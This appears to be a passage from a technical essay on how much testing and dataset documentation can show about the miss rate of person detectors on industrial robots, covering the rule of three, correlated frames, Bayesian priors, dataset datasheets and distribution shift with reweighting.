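The hours in the last column don't depend on how often the robot encounters people, because a busier robot needs more encounters but also collects them faster. The frequency does matter if the developer stages the encounters. Staging 180 million at a rate of one every ten seconds, day and night, would take 57 years. A robot that people approach only once a day needs 125,000 clean encounters for the same limit, which would take about two weeks to stage at that rate. A floor plan that keeps people away from the robot therefore reduces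 both the risk and the number of clean encounters needed to test the detector.

Butler and Finelli found the same effect for a much stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. Assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second, they calculated that checking this would take more than a million years for a system with ten inputs a second and 16 days for one with a single input a month. They were not optimistic about using this, since systems with few inputs usually also take longer to process each one. With person detectors, the bottleneck is collecting data. A computer can process recorded pictures faster than the camera took them, but somebody still has to physically walk through every new encounter.

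Assuming that every miss is dangerous is pessimistic. If only one miss in ten could lead to an injury, 18 million encounters would be enough for the PL d limit, but the developer would then need evidence for that one-in-ten figure.

Staging 1,000 test encounters is a lot of work. If the detector finds the person every time, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.3%. At 60 encounters an hour, that allows one miss every five and a half hours, which is 180,000 times the maximum failure rate for PL d.

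### Nine frames in a row

Kurzidem and colleagues tried to close a gap of this kind by combining frames. They assessed the risks of the arm that shares a hall with workers and carts under three ceiling cameras, and set a top-level requirement that a forceful collision between the arm and a person be improbable. From this they derived the requirement that the detector have a "sufficiently low" rate of misses within the operating conditions, which they defined by the PL b limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

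Their test set has 2,520 frames in which annotators labelled 7,532 people. The detector missed 1,897 of them, a miss rate of 0.2518. They acknowledge that this is far from meeting the requirement, but the arm doesn't have to rely on a single frame. If the system overlooks a person only when the detector misses them in n consecutive frames, and if each miss is independent of the others, the probability of overlooking someone is 0.2518ⁿ. This is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for eight frames and 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ for nine. Kurzidem and colleagues conclude that nine consecutive frames satisfy the requirement.

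They require the samples to be statistically independent, which they equate with having no systematic errors or functional insufficiencies. But in the same paper they describe three groups of such insufficiencies. The detector may fail when something hides part of the person, such as a box they are carrying, when the person is in an unusual pose, such as crouching to tie a shoe, or when the person has an unexpected appearance, such as wearing a fire-protection suit. Their own results therefore show that the condition does not hold, and the nine-frame calculation is best read as an illustration of what combining frames could achieve for an ideal detector. They planned another round of development to address the three weaknesses.

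Multiplying miss rates can go wrong in several ways, one of which is mixing up units. Here, 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ is the probability for each group of nine frames, or roughly for each encounter if the person has to be found within the first nine, while the limit of 10⁻⁵ is a rate per hour. At 60 encounters an hour, 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter becomes 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is too high even for PL a. This mistake would be easy to fix, because under the same assumptions, using twelve frames instead of nine would bring the hourly rate below 10⁻⁵.

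The assumption of independence costs far more. Suppose 1% of people are invisible to the detector for the whole encounter, and it misses everyone else at random in 24.4% of frames. The miss rate per frame is still 0.2518, so the test result would look exactly the same. But the probability of missing a person in all nine frames is now

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.244⁹ ≈ 0.01

or about 1%, some 2,500 times the calculated value. At 60 encounters an hour, the system would overlook somebody about every 100 minutes. Using a hundred frames instead of nine would change nothing, because the remaining 1% is the invisible people.

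All three weaknesses can last this long. A worker carrying a box towards a camera stays hidden behind the box for as long as they walk that way, and a fire-protection suit looks the same in every frame. The overall probability can be below 10⁻⁵ per encounter only if fewer than one person in 100,000 is persistently invisible. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 300,000 separate encounters to show that, and the nine-frame calculation was meant to avoid the need for so many.

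Correlated frames also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Survey statisticians use a formula for clustered samples to account for this. If each encounter supplies m frames, and the results of any two frames from the same encounter have a correlation of r, then n frames are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With 50 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, 2,520 frames are equivalent to about 99. If all the frames in an encounter gave the same result, they would be equivalent to about 50, the number of encounters. Kurzidem and colleagues report frames and labelled people but not separate encounters, so a reader can't do this calculation for their test.

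Raising the per-frame miss rate to the ninth power is valid only if a single detection in nine frames is enough to stop the arm. That rule increases false alarms. If the detector mistakes a cart for a person in 1% of frames, again independently, the arm stops for about 9% of carts within nine frames. Developers often reduce false alarms by requiring detections in most of the frames. If the system required at least five detections in nine frames, it would overlook about 5% of people even if all the frames were independent, because five misses would be enough to make it fail.

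Relying on later frames also delays detection. The published description gives no frame rate, but at ten frames a second, a person whom the detector finds only in the ninth frame has been walking for 0.8 seconds since the first frame. In the earlier example, that delay would increase the protective separation distance from 1.78 to 3.86 metres. At thirty frames a second, the added distance would be a third as large, but successive frames would be even more alike.

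Finally, Kurzidem and colleagues looked for situations in which detectors struggle, and the test set includes people who are hidden or completely covered, so the 25% does not estimate how often the detector would miss people in a factory. If half of such a test set were hard cases, of which the detector misses 45%, and half were easy ones, of which it misses 5%, the overall miss rate would be 25%. In a factory where only 2% of cases are hard, the miss rate would be 5.8%. A hard test set is good for finding weaknesses, and this one found some, but to estimate a failure rate, each kind of case has to be as common in the test set as it would be in use. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, make this a condition of statistical testing and call the list of situations and their frequencies the operational profile.

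### The classic limits

Engineers faced such requirements long before they used learned detectors. Butler and Finelli at NASA studied aircraft and other life-critical systems, whose developers had to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ over one to ten hours. A probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours means a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the average wait would be 114 years.

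They also tested reliability growth models as a way around the problem. Developers using such a model record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extrapolate the trend. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 per input as testers removed its first bugs. According to the extrapolated trend, reaching the required level would have meant removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years of testing.

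Robots are an easier case because the limits for PL b, c and d all lie in the range Butler and Finelli call moderate, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. They reserve the term ultrareliability for rates below 10⁻⁷. A thousand robots, each working 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate the 3 million hours needed for PL d in one year. However, they would all have to run the same software in comparable halls, and somebody would have to notice every miss. Until the year was over, people would also be working beside robots whose failure rate nobody had shown to be acceptable.

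Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, did this calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three a car maker needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show that its cars are at least as safe. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, estimated that 100 cars driving around the clock would need more than 12 years to cover the distance, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. A company can therefore reach roughly the required mileage, but Waymo did so by deploying its cars. The mileage alone also doesn't show that the cars are as safe as human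 drivers, because the rule of three requires that there were no fatalities and that the cars' failure rate stayed the same throughout.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a conclusion much like Butler and Finelli's in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Other writers have often cited Littlewood and Strigini for a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, but in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) they denied having set one. How much a developer can show depends on the system, the strength of the claim, the confidence required and the money available for tests. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, recommends probabilistic testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* it also notes how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

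The 2011 article gives a warning that applies to tests with simulated people. Fast, cheap computers make very long test runs possible, so the number of tests may stop being the main limit. The main limit is then doubt about the test equipment, especially the oracle, which is the procedure that decides whether each answer was right. For a detector tested on recordings, the oracle is the annotators' labels, and adding more recordings doesn't correct for people the annotators missed. In a simulator, every person's position is known, which removes that problem, but the result then depends on whether the detector responds to simulated workers as it does to real ones.

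### What prior knowledge can replace

Developers usually know something about a system's failure rate before they test it. Bayesian methods use this knowledge by starting from a probability distribution over possible failure rates (the prior) and updating it with the test results. But a complete prior contains more detail than anyone really knows, and when a test produces no failures, that detail can determine the conclusion about the failure rate.

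Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. In their version, the assessor states how confident they are, before the test, that the failure rate meets an ambitious engineering goal. The method considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. For a test without failures, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below a limit p is then at least

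θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where ε is the goal and θ is the prior confidence that the system meets it. The worst case puts the rest of the probability right at the limit, because a system that only just fails the requirement is the hardest to tell from a good one.

The next table gives the number of failure-free tests needed to bring this confidence to 95% when the goal is a hundred times stricter than the limit. The limit is the death rate of human drivers for cars and one miss in 60 million encounters for the robot. The figures for cars at 90% and 10% come from Zhao and colleagues, and the others follow from their formula and the rule of three.

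| Prior confidence in the goal | Car: miles without a fatality | Robot: encounters without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 45 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 178 million |
| 10% | 476 million | 312 million |
| Rule of three, no prior | 275 million | 180 million |

At 50% prior confidence, the conservative method and the rule of three nearly agree. Prior confidence of 90% saves three quarters of the testing, and at 95% the formula requires no testing at all, since the assessor already believed what the test was supposed to show. The saving is therefore justified only if there is good evidence for the prior confidence. For the robot, the assessor would have to be 90% sure, before the test, that the system misses fewer than one encounter in six billion. Zhao and colleagues expect such confidence to come from simple safety subsystems that need no machine learning and that engineers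 can verify by conventional means. A laser scanner behind the detector might justify it. It is hard to see how a learned detector could do so alone, because there is no record of similar detectors, verified in a similar way, that later proved this reliable.

The method also can't support any claim stricter than the goal, however long the test. Once failures occur, it can require many more miles than an ordinary uniform prior. In an example with 43 deaths, showing that cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes 6.4 billion miles with the uniform prior and 78.9 billion with the conservative method, even at 90% prior confidence. But Zhao and colleagues show that a practical amount of testing can support modest claims. For vehicles in restricted industrial or agricultural areas, a limit of one failure in 1,000 miles and a goal of one in 10,000 require fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure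 at 90% prior confidence.

All these calculations assume that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao, in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), call this assumption a postulate, though a reasonable one when demands are rare and both the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. Separate encounters with a robot come closer to meeting these conditions than successive frames do, but they may still not be independent, for example if the same worker returns in the same suit twenty times in a shift.

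Their own method lets the assessor doubt that test results are independent. The model has two unknowns, the probability that a test fails and the probability that a failure follows another failure. If the second is higher, failures cluster. In the first example in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, an assessor is 75% confident that the failure probability is no worse than 10⁻⁵ and wants to show that it is below 10⁻⁴. If tests are independent, each one that passes increases confidence. If the assessor gives any weight to clustering, confidence rises at first and then falls, even if every test passes.

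Salako and Zhao found that a few isolated failures can leave an assessor more confident in a system than no failures, because they are evidence that the test results are not all copies of one another. If every result simply repeats the first, a million successes contain no more information than one, and an unreliable system can easily produce one success. A system that fails once in 100,000 tests would hardly ever complete many millions of independent tests without a failure. As a perfect run gets longer, it therefore better fits explanations such as that the tests were all easy or that the oracle missed failures.

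Software simple enough to be free of faults, such as some reactor protection systems, is an exception, because perfection explains an endless run of successes as well as clustering does. A detector that has already missed a worker tying a shoe does not qualify. Even for software that might be perfect, doubt about independence limits what testing can achieve. By Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor who is 70% sure that the software is perfect, and gives clustering a probability of 10%, can never be more than about 87.5% confident.

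### Testing again on the same data

Both the rule of three and the Bayesian methods also assume that the developer did not use the test results to choose or improve the detector. In practice, developers test many versions. Suppose a team has 20 versions, all with a true miss rate of 2%, and tests each on 1,000 independent encounters. A version misses 20 people on average, but the best of the 20 will typically miss only about 12, by chance. If the team selects that version, it will report a miss rate of about 1.2%, although the version's miss rate in use will still be 2%.

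Testing many versions also weakens the 95% confidence. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 300 encounters without a miss. If a team tests 20 such detectors and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. A team that decides on the 20 versions in advance can correct for this by reducing each version's chance of getting through from 5% to 0.25%, which takes about 600 encounters per version instead of 300.

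No such simple correction exists if the team studies the misses, retrains the detector and tests it on the same encounters again. Suppose the detector misses one worker in 300, the team adds similar pictures to the training data, and the new version finds all 300. The team knows that the new version handles that situation in that recording, but it can't use the rule of three to claim a miss rate below 1%, because it changed the detector until the detector passed this test.

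Kurzidem and colleagues added difficult situations to their test set while they were comparing detectors on it. This is sensible during development because it shows where the detectors fail, but it distorts the score. Adding hard cases raises the measured miss rate, while picking the detector that does best on them lowers it. The size of either effect cannot be determined from the final score.

The usual remedy is to hold back a second test set and use it once, on the finished detector. After that it becomes development data. If the developer then retrains the detector, the count of encounters without a failure starts again, unless there is good reason to believe the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how the strength of this belief changes the number of miles a new version must drive, for a car whose earlier version has driven the 69 million fatality-free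 miles in the table. If the new version is certain to be no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs 19 million more. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than twice what the first version needed, because the assessor's 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied only to the first version.

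## What dataset documentation can show

After 300 encounters without a miss, a developer can claim a miss rate below 1% only for encounters like those 300. If they all took place in daylight with workers in blue overalls, the claim covers only those conditions. Assessors can't tell from the score which conditions were tested, and a dataset may contain too many pictures for anyone to look through. They therefore rely on dataset documentation, the written record of what a dataset contains, how its makers collected and labelled it, and what it lacks.

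### Datasheets, Data Cards and Croissant

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The makers of the dataset answer questions about its purpose, composition, collection, labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Many of these concern consent, funding or licences. A safety assessor needs the answers to a smaller group:

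- Is the dataset a sample of something larger, and how did the makers check that it represents the whole?
- Which subpopulations does it identify, and how many of each does it contain?
- What equipment recorded the data, and how did the makers validate it?
- How did they divide the data for training and testing, and why?
- What errors and redundancies does it contain?
- For which tasks should nobody use it?

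In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and colleagues give age and gender as examples of subpopulations. For a robot, posture, work clothing and camera height matter at least as much. Gebru and colleagues expect users to adapt the datasheet questions to their own field.

The comparison with electronics is limited because there is no standard test for whether a dataset represents a factory. International standards do specify how to test a capacitor, so another laboratory can repeat the measurements on the capacitor's datasheet. Gebru and colleagues accept this limit and write that a datasheet is not meant as proof of a dataset's composition.

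*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) presents a more compact record, developed at Google, that covers 31 themes, including missing attributes, outlying examples, exclusion criteria and the risks of using the data in practice. The dataset's makers answer questions about each theme at three levels of detail. For people standing behind loads, the broadest question would be whether the dataset contains any. The next would be how many there are and how much of each person is visible, and the most detailed would be why the makers included these cases and left out others. Pushkarna and colleagues found that the broad questions were the easiest to answer and the least useful, while the detailed ones were the hardest because the makers had to write down what they knew but had never recorded.

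Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) sets out its four layers: general information, the files, the structure of the records in them, and the meaning of those records, such as which belong to the test set. According to MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind the format, 700,000 datasets now have Croissant descriptions, but that number doesn't measure their quality. Apart from technical declarations, MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires only a name, a description, a licence, a web address, a creator, a publication date and the files. A dataset can meet these requirements without stating where its pictures come from or who is in them.

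An extension called Croissant-RAI adds 20 optional fields on matters such as collection, annotation and known limitations. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) defines 19 of these fields as text and one as a date. Software can therefore check whether the limitations field has been filled in, but not whether the entry is true or even belongs to the right dataset. In one of the paper's published examples, the entry on biases for ROOTS, a corpus for training language models, describes safety ratings "for each conversation". That description fits DICES-350, a set of rated chatbot conversations that the paper also uses as an example. It looks as if somebody copied the entry into the wrong record.

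Gebru and colleagues wanted people to write datasheets by hand because answering the questions might lead them to change how they collect the data. Croissant mainly makes data easier to find, load and compare. A robot developer can use both, but a record that a repository generates automatically is not evidence that anyone considered cases such as kneeling workers.

### From operating conditions to required cases

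To judge whether a dataset suits a robot, an assessor needs requirements to compare its documentation with. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) contains a template for a requirements specification, which is written before the dataset is built. The template has entries for intended and non-intended uses, two or three typical examples, and requirements on sources and collection methods.

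For a robot, these requirements follow from the operating conditions. The developers list the attributes that could affect the detector and set limits for each. They then write down the assumptions that let them leave things out, and finally name the cases the data must contain.

Shih, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments*, describe a system that monitors the floor right beside a factory robot. Its camera sits about 50 centimetres above the floor and points downwards. At such close range it may capture only part of a person, and the human cases they list are a hand, a foot, a knee, a leg, and a sitting or fallen operator. The table shows what a specification for a similar robot might look like. Its entries are invented, except for the camera position and the listed body parts and postures.

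| Attribute | Limit | Assumption | Cases the data must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 50 cm high, tilted down | Nobody knocks the camera out of place | Feet, knees and hands at the edge of the picture |
| Light | 100 to 1,000 lux | The robot stops if the lighting fails | The darkest aisle; glare from an open loading door |
| People | Trained adult workers | Visitors stay behind a barrier | Workers standing, kneeling, sitting and lying down |
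| Clothing | The plant's work clothes | Everyone wears safety shoes | Gloves; shoes the same colour as the floor |
| Lens | Cleaned once per shift | Dirt builds up slowly | Dusty and scratched lenses |

Each assumption excludes cases from the dataset, and someone else then has to make sure the assumption holds. If the data contain no children because visitors stay behind a barrier, the plant has to maintain the barrier. If the data contain no dark scenes because the robot stops when the lighting fails, the robot needs a way to measure light.

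The specification also has to define what counts as a person. Shih and colleagues' table of reactions lists gloves both among small tools, which the robot may drive over, and among protective equipment, for which it stops or takes another route. The robot always stops for a hand. Annotators therefore need a rule for labelling a gloved hand, and an assessor should be able to find that rule in the documentation.

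### A dataset checked against a safety requirement

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, from Bosch and the University of York, carried out the whole procedure for a self-driving car. They started with the requirement that the car stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They specified the operating conditions as British roads in daylight and variable weather, and assumed that people cross only at the crossing.

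From this they derived requirements for the detector. When the car is 50 metres away, the detector must find people who are on the crossing or within a metre of it. It may miss each person in no more than one frame in five, and it must locate them to within 50 centimetres. Gauerhof and colleagues base the 50 metres on a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that slows the car by 20 km/h each second. At that rate, though, the car would stop in three seconds and only 25 metres. The other 25 metres would give it 1.5 seconds to detect the person and react, although the paper doesn't explain the figure this way. A car with slower software would therefore need test pictures of people farther away.

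They then wrote 14 requirements for the data and compared them with JAAD, a public collection of pedestrian videos filmed from cars. The table shows the main results.

| Requirement | Finding for JAAD |
|---|---|
| Types of crossing found in the UK | Filmed in North America and Eastern Europe; no pelican crossings |
| The kinds of people who use UK crossings | Children and a man with a buggy, but nobody with a disability, an umbrella or a waterproof jacket |
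| Camera format and position like the car's | Met |
| Enough variety in weather, light and people | Some rain and snow; no fog, no sunset, nobody running |
| Distances up to the 50 metres at which the car must decide | Most people are much closer |
| Effects of camera faults | None |
| Every pedestrian correctly labelled | No information on how anyone checked the labels |

Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that JAAD is not sufficient for their purpose. Its most serious gap is probably that it has few pictures of distant pedestrians. The researchers trained a detector on JAAD and measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over different levels of false alarms. This was 29% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall but 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Pedestrians that small are often far away, so the detector did worst on people at the distance where the car has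 to decide.

Some of the judgements are open to dispute. JAAD met the camera format requirement because its resolution was compatible with the car's camera, but the same paper warns that lenses differ in distortion and notes that JAAD's makers used consumer video cameras. Five requirements specify a "sufficient range" of something without giving a number, so two assessors could disagree about the same data. The requirements for labels are easier to check. A box must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

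Even an accurate datasheet entry can mislead if its terms are too broad. The entry "weather: snow" would cover both falling snow and snow on the ground, but the snow in JAAD is all on the ground. That makes it less surprising that, for people in full view, the detector's miss rate was lower in snow than overall in three of the four size groups for which the paper gives both figures.

### What robot studies record about their data

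*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether general-purpose models that answer questions about pictures could warn of danger around mobile robots. It uses recordings from two public datasets, HuRoN and CrowdBot, and from the robot maker PAL Robotics. The next table compares its descriptions of these recordings with Gauerhof and colleagues' description of JAAD. The table includes only details published with the results, and the datasets' publishers may document more.

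| | JAAD | HuRoN | PAL Robotics | CrowdBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Five, with most videos from one | Five indoor environments | Indoors, number not given | Outdoor crowds, number not given |
| Recordings | 25 videos of marked crossings | 15, with 16,862 frames | 3, with 9,249 frames | 7, with 8,801 frames |
| Camera position | Below the car's rear-view mirror | Not given | Not given | Not given |
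| Light and weather | Some rain and snow, no fog | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Ages, clothing, postures | Partly given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Labels | A box around each pedestrian | "Unsafe": contact, or a pedestrian within 0.6 m | "Unsafe": any obstacle in front within 0.35 m | "Unsafe": a pedestrian or obstacle within 0.5 m |
| Split between training and test data | Not given | No training on these data | No training on these data | No training on these data |
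| What an assessor could not learn | How reliable the boxes are | Whether anybody sits or crouches | Whether a person was near the robot | Whether the nearest thing was a person |

Farooq and colleagues state their labelling rules, which show that "unsafe" has three meanings. A pedestrian 55 centimetres from the robot makes a frame unsafe in HuRoN but only "potentially unsafe" in CrowdBot. In the three PAL recordings, the label depends on a laser scan of whatever is in front of the robot, which may be a wall. These recordings supply 962 of the 1,419 unsafe frames, about two thirds. An assessor therefore couldn't use the combined result as evidence about detecting people. The assessor also couldn't inspect the PAL recordings, because they are confidential.

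The published counts also help readers interpret the scores. Of the 34,912 frames, 24,996 are safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would be right 71.6% of the time. The best model reached 73.4%, and no configuration recognised more than 1.1% of the unsafe frames. Without the counts, a reader might have taken 73.4% for a moderate success. Farooq and colleagues caution against relying on accuracy alone.

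### Leakage between training and test data

A detector can score well on a test because it was trained on nearly the same pictures. This is called leakage, and it happens easily with video when a developer assigns each frame at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing. A test frame in the middle of a recording then has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set. At 30 frames a second, a person walking at 1.6 m/s moves only about 5 centimetres between neighbouring frames, so the test partly measures whether the detector has memorised a particular worker in front of a particular shelf.

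The right split depends on the claim. If the robot will meet the same workers in the same hall, it may be enough to keep all the frames of an encounter on the same side of the split. A claim about new workers requires a split by person, and a claim about new sites requires a split by site. Splitting by site can leave very few units to divide. The HuRoN recordings would provide only five, one per environment, however many frames they contain.

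Gauerhof and colleagues report a 29% miss rate for their detector on "images in the dataset" but don't explain how they divided the videos for training and testing. If they divided them by frame, the miss rate on new videos would probably be higher. Answering the datasheet question about splits and the reasons for them would show how they divided the videos.

A machine-readable record can make the check automatic if its makers include the right information. In Akhtar and colleagues' example, a few lines of code load a set of clothing pictures and assign the first 80% of the records to training. This works for separate pictures, but in a dataset of video frames the same split could divide an encounter between training and test data, and shuffling the frames first would divide almost every encounter this way. Version 1.1 of Croissant lets makers link each record to its source but doesn't require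 it. A program could use these links to list every test frame whose recording also supplied training frames.

When somebody else has trained a model, documentation of the test set can't rule out that the training data included the test pictures. Farooq and colleagues did not train their three models on the robot recordings, so they did not need to split the recordings into training and test sets. But other developers had already trained the models on very large collections of data, which may have included the public HuRoN and CrowdBot pictures. To check this, an assessor would also need a record of the training data.

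### Documented, representative and sufficient

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) links the composition section of a datasheet to completeness and representativeness, and recommends that no training dataset enter a company's registry without a datasheet. The link is real but easy to overrate, because a dataset can be documented without being representative, and vice versa. A dataset is documented if its record describes it accurately. It is representative if its encounters resemble those in the workplace and occur about as often. It is sufficient for a claim if it also contains enough independent cases of the kind the claim covers.

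Suppose a robot will work in a cold store where everyone wears a hooded parka, and the claim is that its detector misses fewer than 1% of people there. The manufacturer has two datasets, and the detector finds everyone in both.

The larger dataset comes from a car plant and contains 5,000 encounters. Its datasheet gives the camera height, the shifts, the number of people in each posture and the split by worker, and records that nobody wore a hood. By the rule of three, the test supports a miss rate below 0.06% in the car plant. For the cold store, the datasheet mainly shows precisely what is missing. The manufacturer can use this to plan new recordings, but better documentation wouldn't make the existing dataset more representative.

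The smaller dataset contains 400 encounters from the cold store itself, in a folder without notes. If they are independent and typical, they support a miss rate below 0.75%, and the claim holds. But two colleagues may have recorded them all in one morning, or an engineer may have deleted the blurred recordings. An assessor can see the hoods in the pictures and may be able to recover the dates from the files, but any deleted recordings would have left no trace. The dataset may well be representative, but without notes nobody can show that it is.

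Even with perfect documentation, the 400 encounters would not support every claim about the cold store. If only 12 of them show someone kneeling, detecting all 12 is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 22% for kneeling workers. A developer could stage more encounters with kneeling workers, and Gauerhof and colleagues require "comparable representation" of each relevant class. The overall miss rate would then no longer apply to the store, because the dataset would have a different mix of postures. But if the documentation records the posture in each encounter, the developer can calculate a miss rate for each posture and weight it by how often that posture occurs in the store.

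Documentation matters much less for showing that a detector fails. If the detector misses a hooded worker in an undocumented image, the assessor has found a weakness, no matter who took the picture or why.

### The objection that documentation is paperwork

Pushkarna and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this objection. The people who filled in their Data Cards tended to copy a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the template, which spread errors from the first card to the others. Some deleted questions. When they were unsure of an answer, they wrote "N/A". A safety assessor can't tell from that entry whether nobody kneels at the site or nobody checked, and the two call for opposite decisions. The researchers also asked 30 experts for examples of documentation, and the experts could quickly name poor ones but no exemplary ones.

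Makers of datasets also have reasons to be vague. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet takes time and may expose a company to legal risks. When they tested their questions, product teams were likely to avoid the ones on law and ethics if these were grouped in one section. If a robot manufacturer writes that its dataset contains "no workers in protective suits", a future claimant could use that statement against it.

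Comparing JAAD's documentation with a list of requirements identified the missing crossings, fog and distant pedestrians before anyone had to drive the car, and showed what to collect next for each gap. Readers can likewise use Farooq and colleagues' labelling rules to reject unsuitable uses of their results. A blank entry is also useful if it prompts the assessor to open the files. None of this proves that documentation prevents accidents. As evidence for their datasheets, Gebru and colleagues report that researchers and companies have begun to use them.

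An assessor can catch a careless record with little effort by drawing 50 encounters at random and comparing the entries for clothing, posture and lighting with the pictures. If the entries for 10% of the encounters were wrong, the chance of finding no error among the 50 would be about 0.5%. This check would expose a copied dataset card, but it can't reveal recordings that the dataset's makers threw away.

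Documentation also can't reveal a factor that nobody thought to record. Gauerhof and colleagues noticed the missing umbrellas because they had the British climate in mind. In a warehouse, an amber beacon on a passing forklift might change the colour of a worker's clothes once a second and cause the detector to miss them. No datasheet will have an entry for beacons until somebody has run into this problem. Gebru and colleagues ask whether a dataset's makers kept the raw data for unanticipated uses. If they did, annotators can go back and mark every frame with a beacon in it, though there will be none if the drivers parked their forklifts during filming.

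## When the workplace differs from the test data

Using a benchmark score to argue that a robot is safe assumes that the workplace matches the test data. It never matches exactly, because racks move, lamps fail and people change their habits. Statisticians call such a difference distribution shift. A developer has to know what has shifted to decide whether an old test result still applies.

### Inputs, frequencies and labels

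Each encounter has a condition c, such as "aisle 4" or "poor light", sensor data x, and a correct answer y, such as "there is a person here". The probability of a particular combination is a product of three factors:

p(c, x, y) = p(c) × p(x | c) × p(y | x, c)

p(c) is the probability that condition c occurs, p(x | c) is the probability of the sensor data x under that condition, and p(y | x, c) is the probability that y is the correct answer given both. If the product of these three probabilities differs between the test data and the workplace, at least one of them differs.

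A change in p(x | c) is a change of inputs. If a plant moves a storage rack two metres towards the robot, so that the camera captures workers in aisle 4 only from the waist up, the aisle is as busy and as bright as before, but the images are new to the detector. A scratched lens or the weather can have the same effect. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), describing a dataset of thermal and colour road images in *Descriptor*, note that people stand out less in thermal images as their surroundings approach body temperature. A detector that passed its test on thermal images in winter may therefore miss people in the same hall in summer.

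A change in p(c) is a change in frequency. If the plant adds a night shift, for example, pictures of dim aisles may look just like the dim pictures in the test set, but they will be much more common.

A change in p(y | x, c) gives the label a new meaning. Suppose the annotators labelled a forklift and its driver together as a vehicle, and the plant then decides that the robot must also stop for drivers, because they sometimes jump out. A detector that correctly ignored drivers under the old rule now misses all of them. If drivers make up 8% of encounters, the miss rate is now at least 8%, although nothing in the hall has changed. Annotators can update the test by relabelling the old recordings.

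The robot can also cause a shift by changing how people behave around it. People tend to keep away from a new machine, but after a few months they may reach past the moving arm, or step in front of it on purpose because they expect it to stop. Such encounters are hard to collect in advance because they depend on how the finished robot behaves. Even a better detector can change them, because workers may come closer to an arm that stops more reliably and leave it less time to stop.

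### Reweighting

Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of people in good light and 2% in poor light. In its test set, 5% of encounters took place in poor light, so the measured miss rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%

On the night shift, 60% of encounters take place in poor light:

0.40 × 0.1% + 0.60 × 2% = 1.24%

The detector is now more than six times as likely to miss somebody, although it works as well as before in either light.

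The developer can calculate the 1.24% without any recordings from the night shift, as long as the test record includes the lighting condition for each encounter. The method, called reweighting, gives each test encounter a weight equal to the frequency of its condition in the workplace divided by the frequency of that condition in the test set.

| | Good light | Poor light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
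| Test encounters | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Misses | 19 | 20 | 39 |
| Weight | 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 | |
| Weighted misses | 8 | 240 | 248 |

Dividing 248 by 20,000 gives 1.24%. The workplace frequencies are easy to measure because a light meter can log them for a few weeks, and nobody has to check whether the detector missed anyone.

Reweighting makes the result less certain because it depends mostly on the 20 misses in poor light. With so few misses, the true miss rate in poor light could plausibly be from 1.2% to 3.1%, which puts the night shift's miss rate between about 0.8% and 1.9%. The 20,000 weighted encounters give about as much precision as 2,700 unweighted ones, according to a standard formula for weighted samples.

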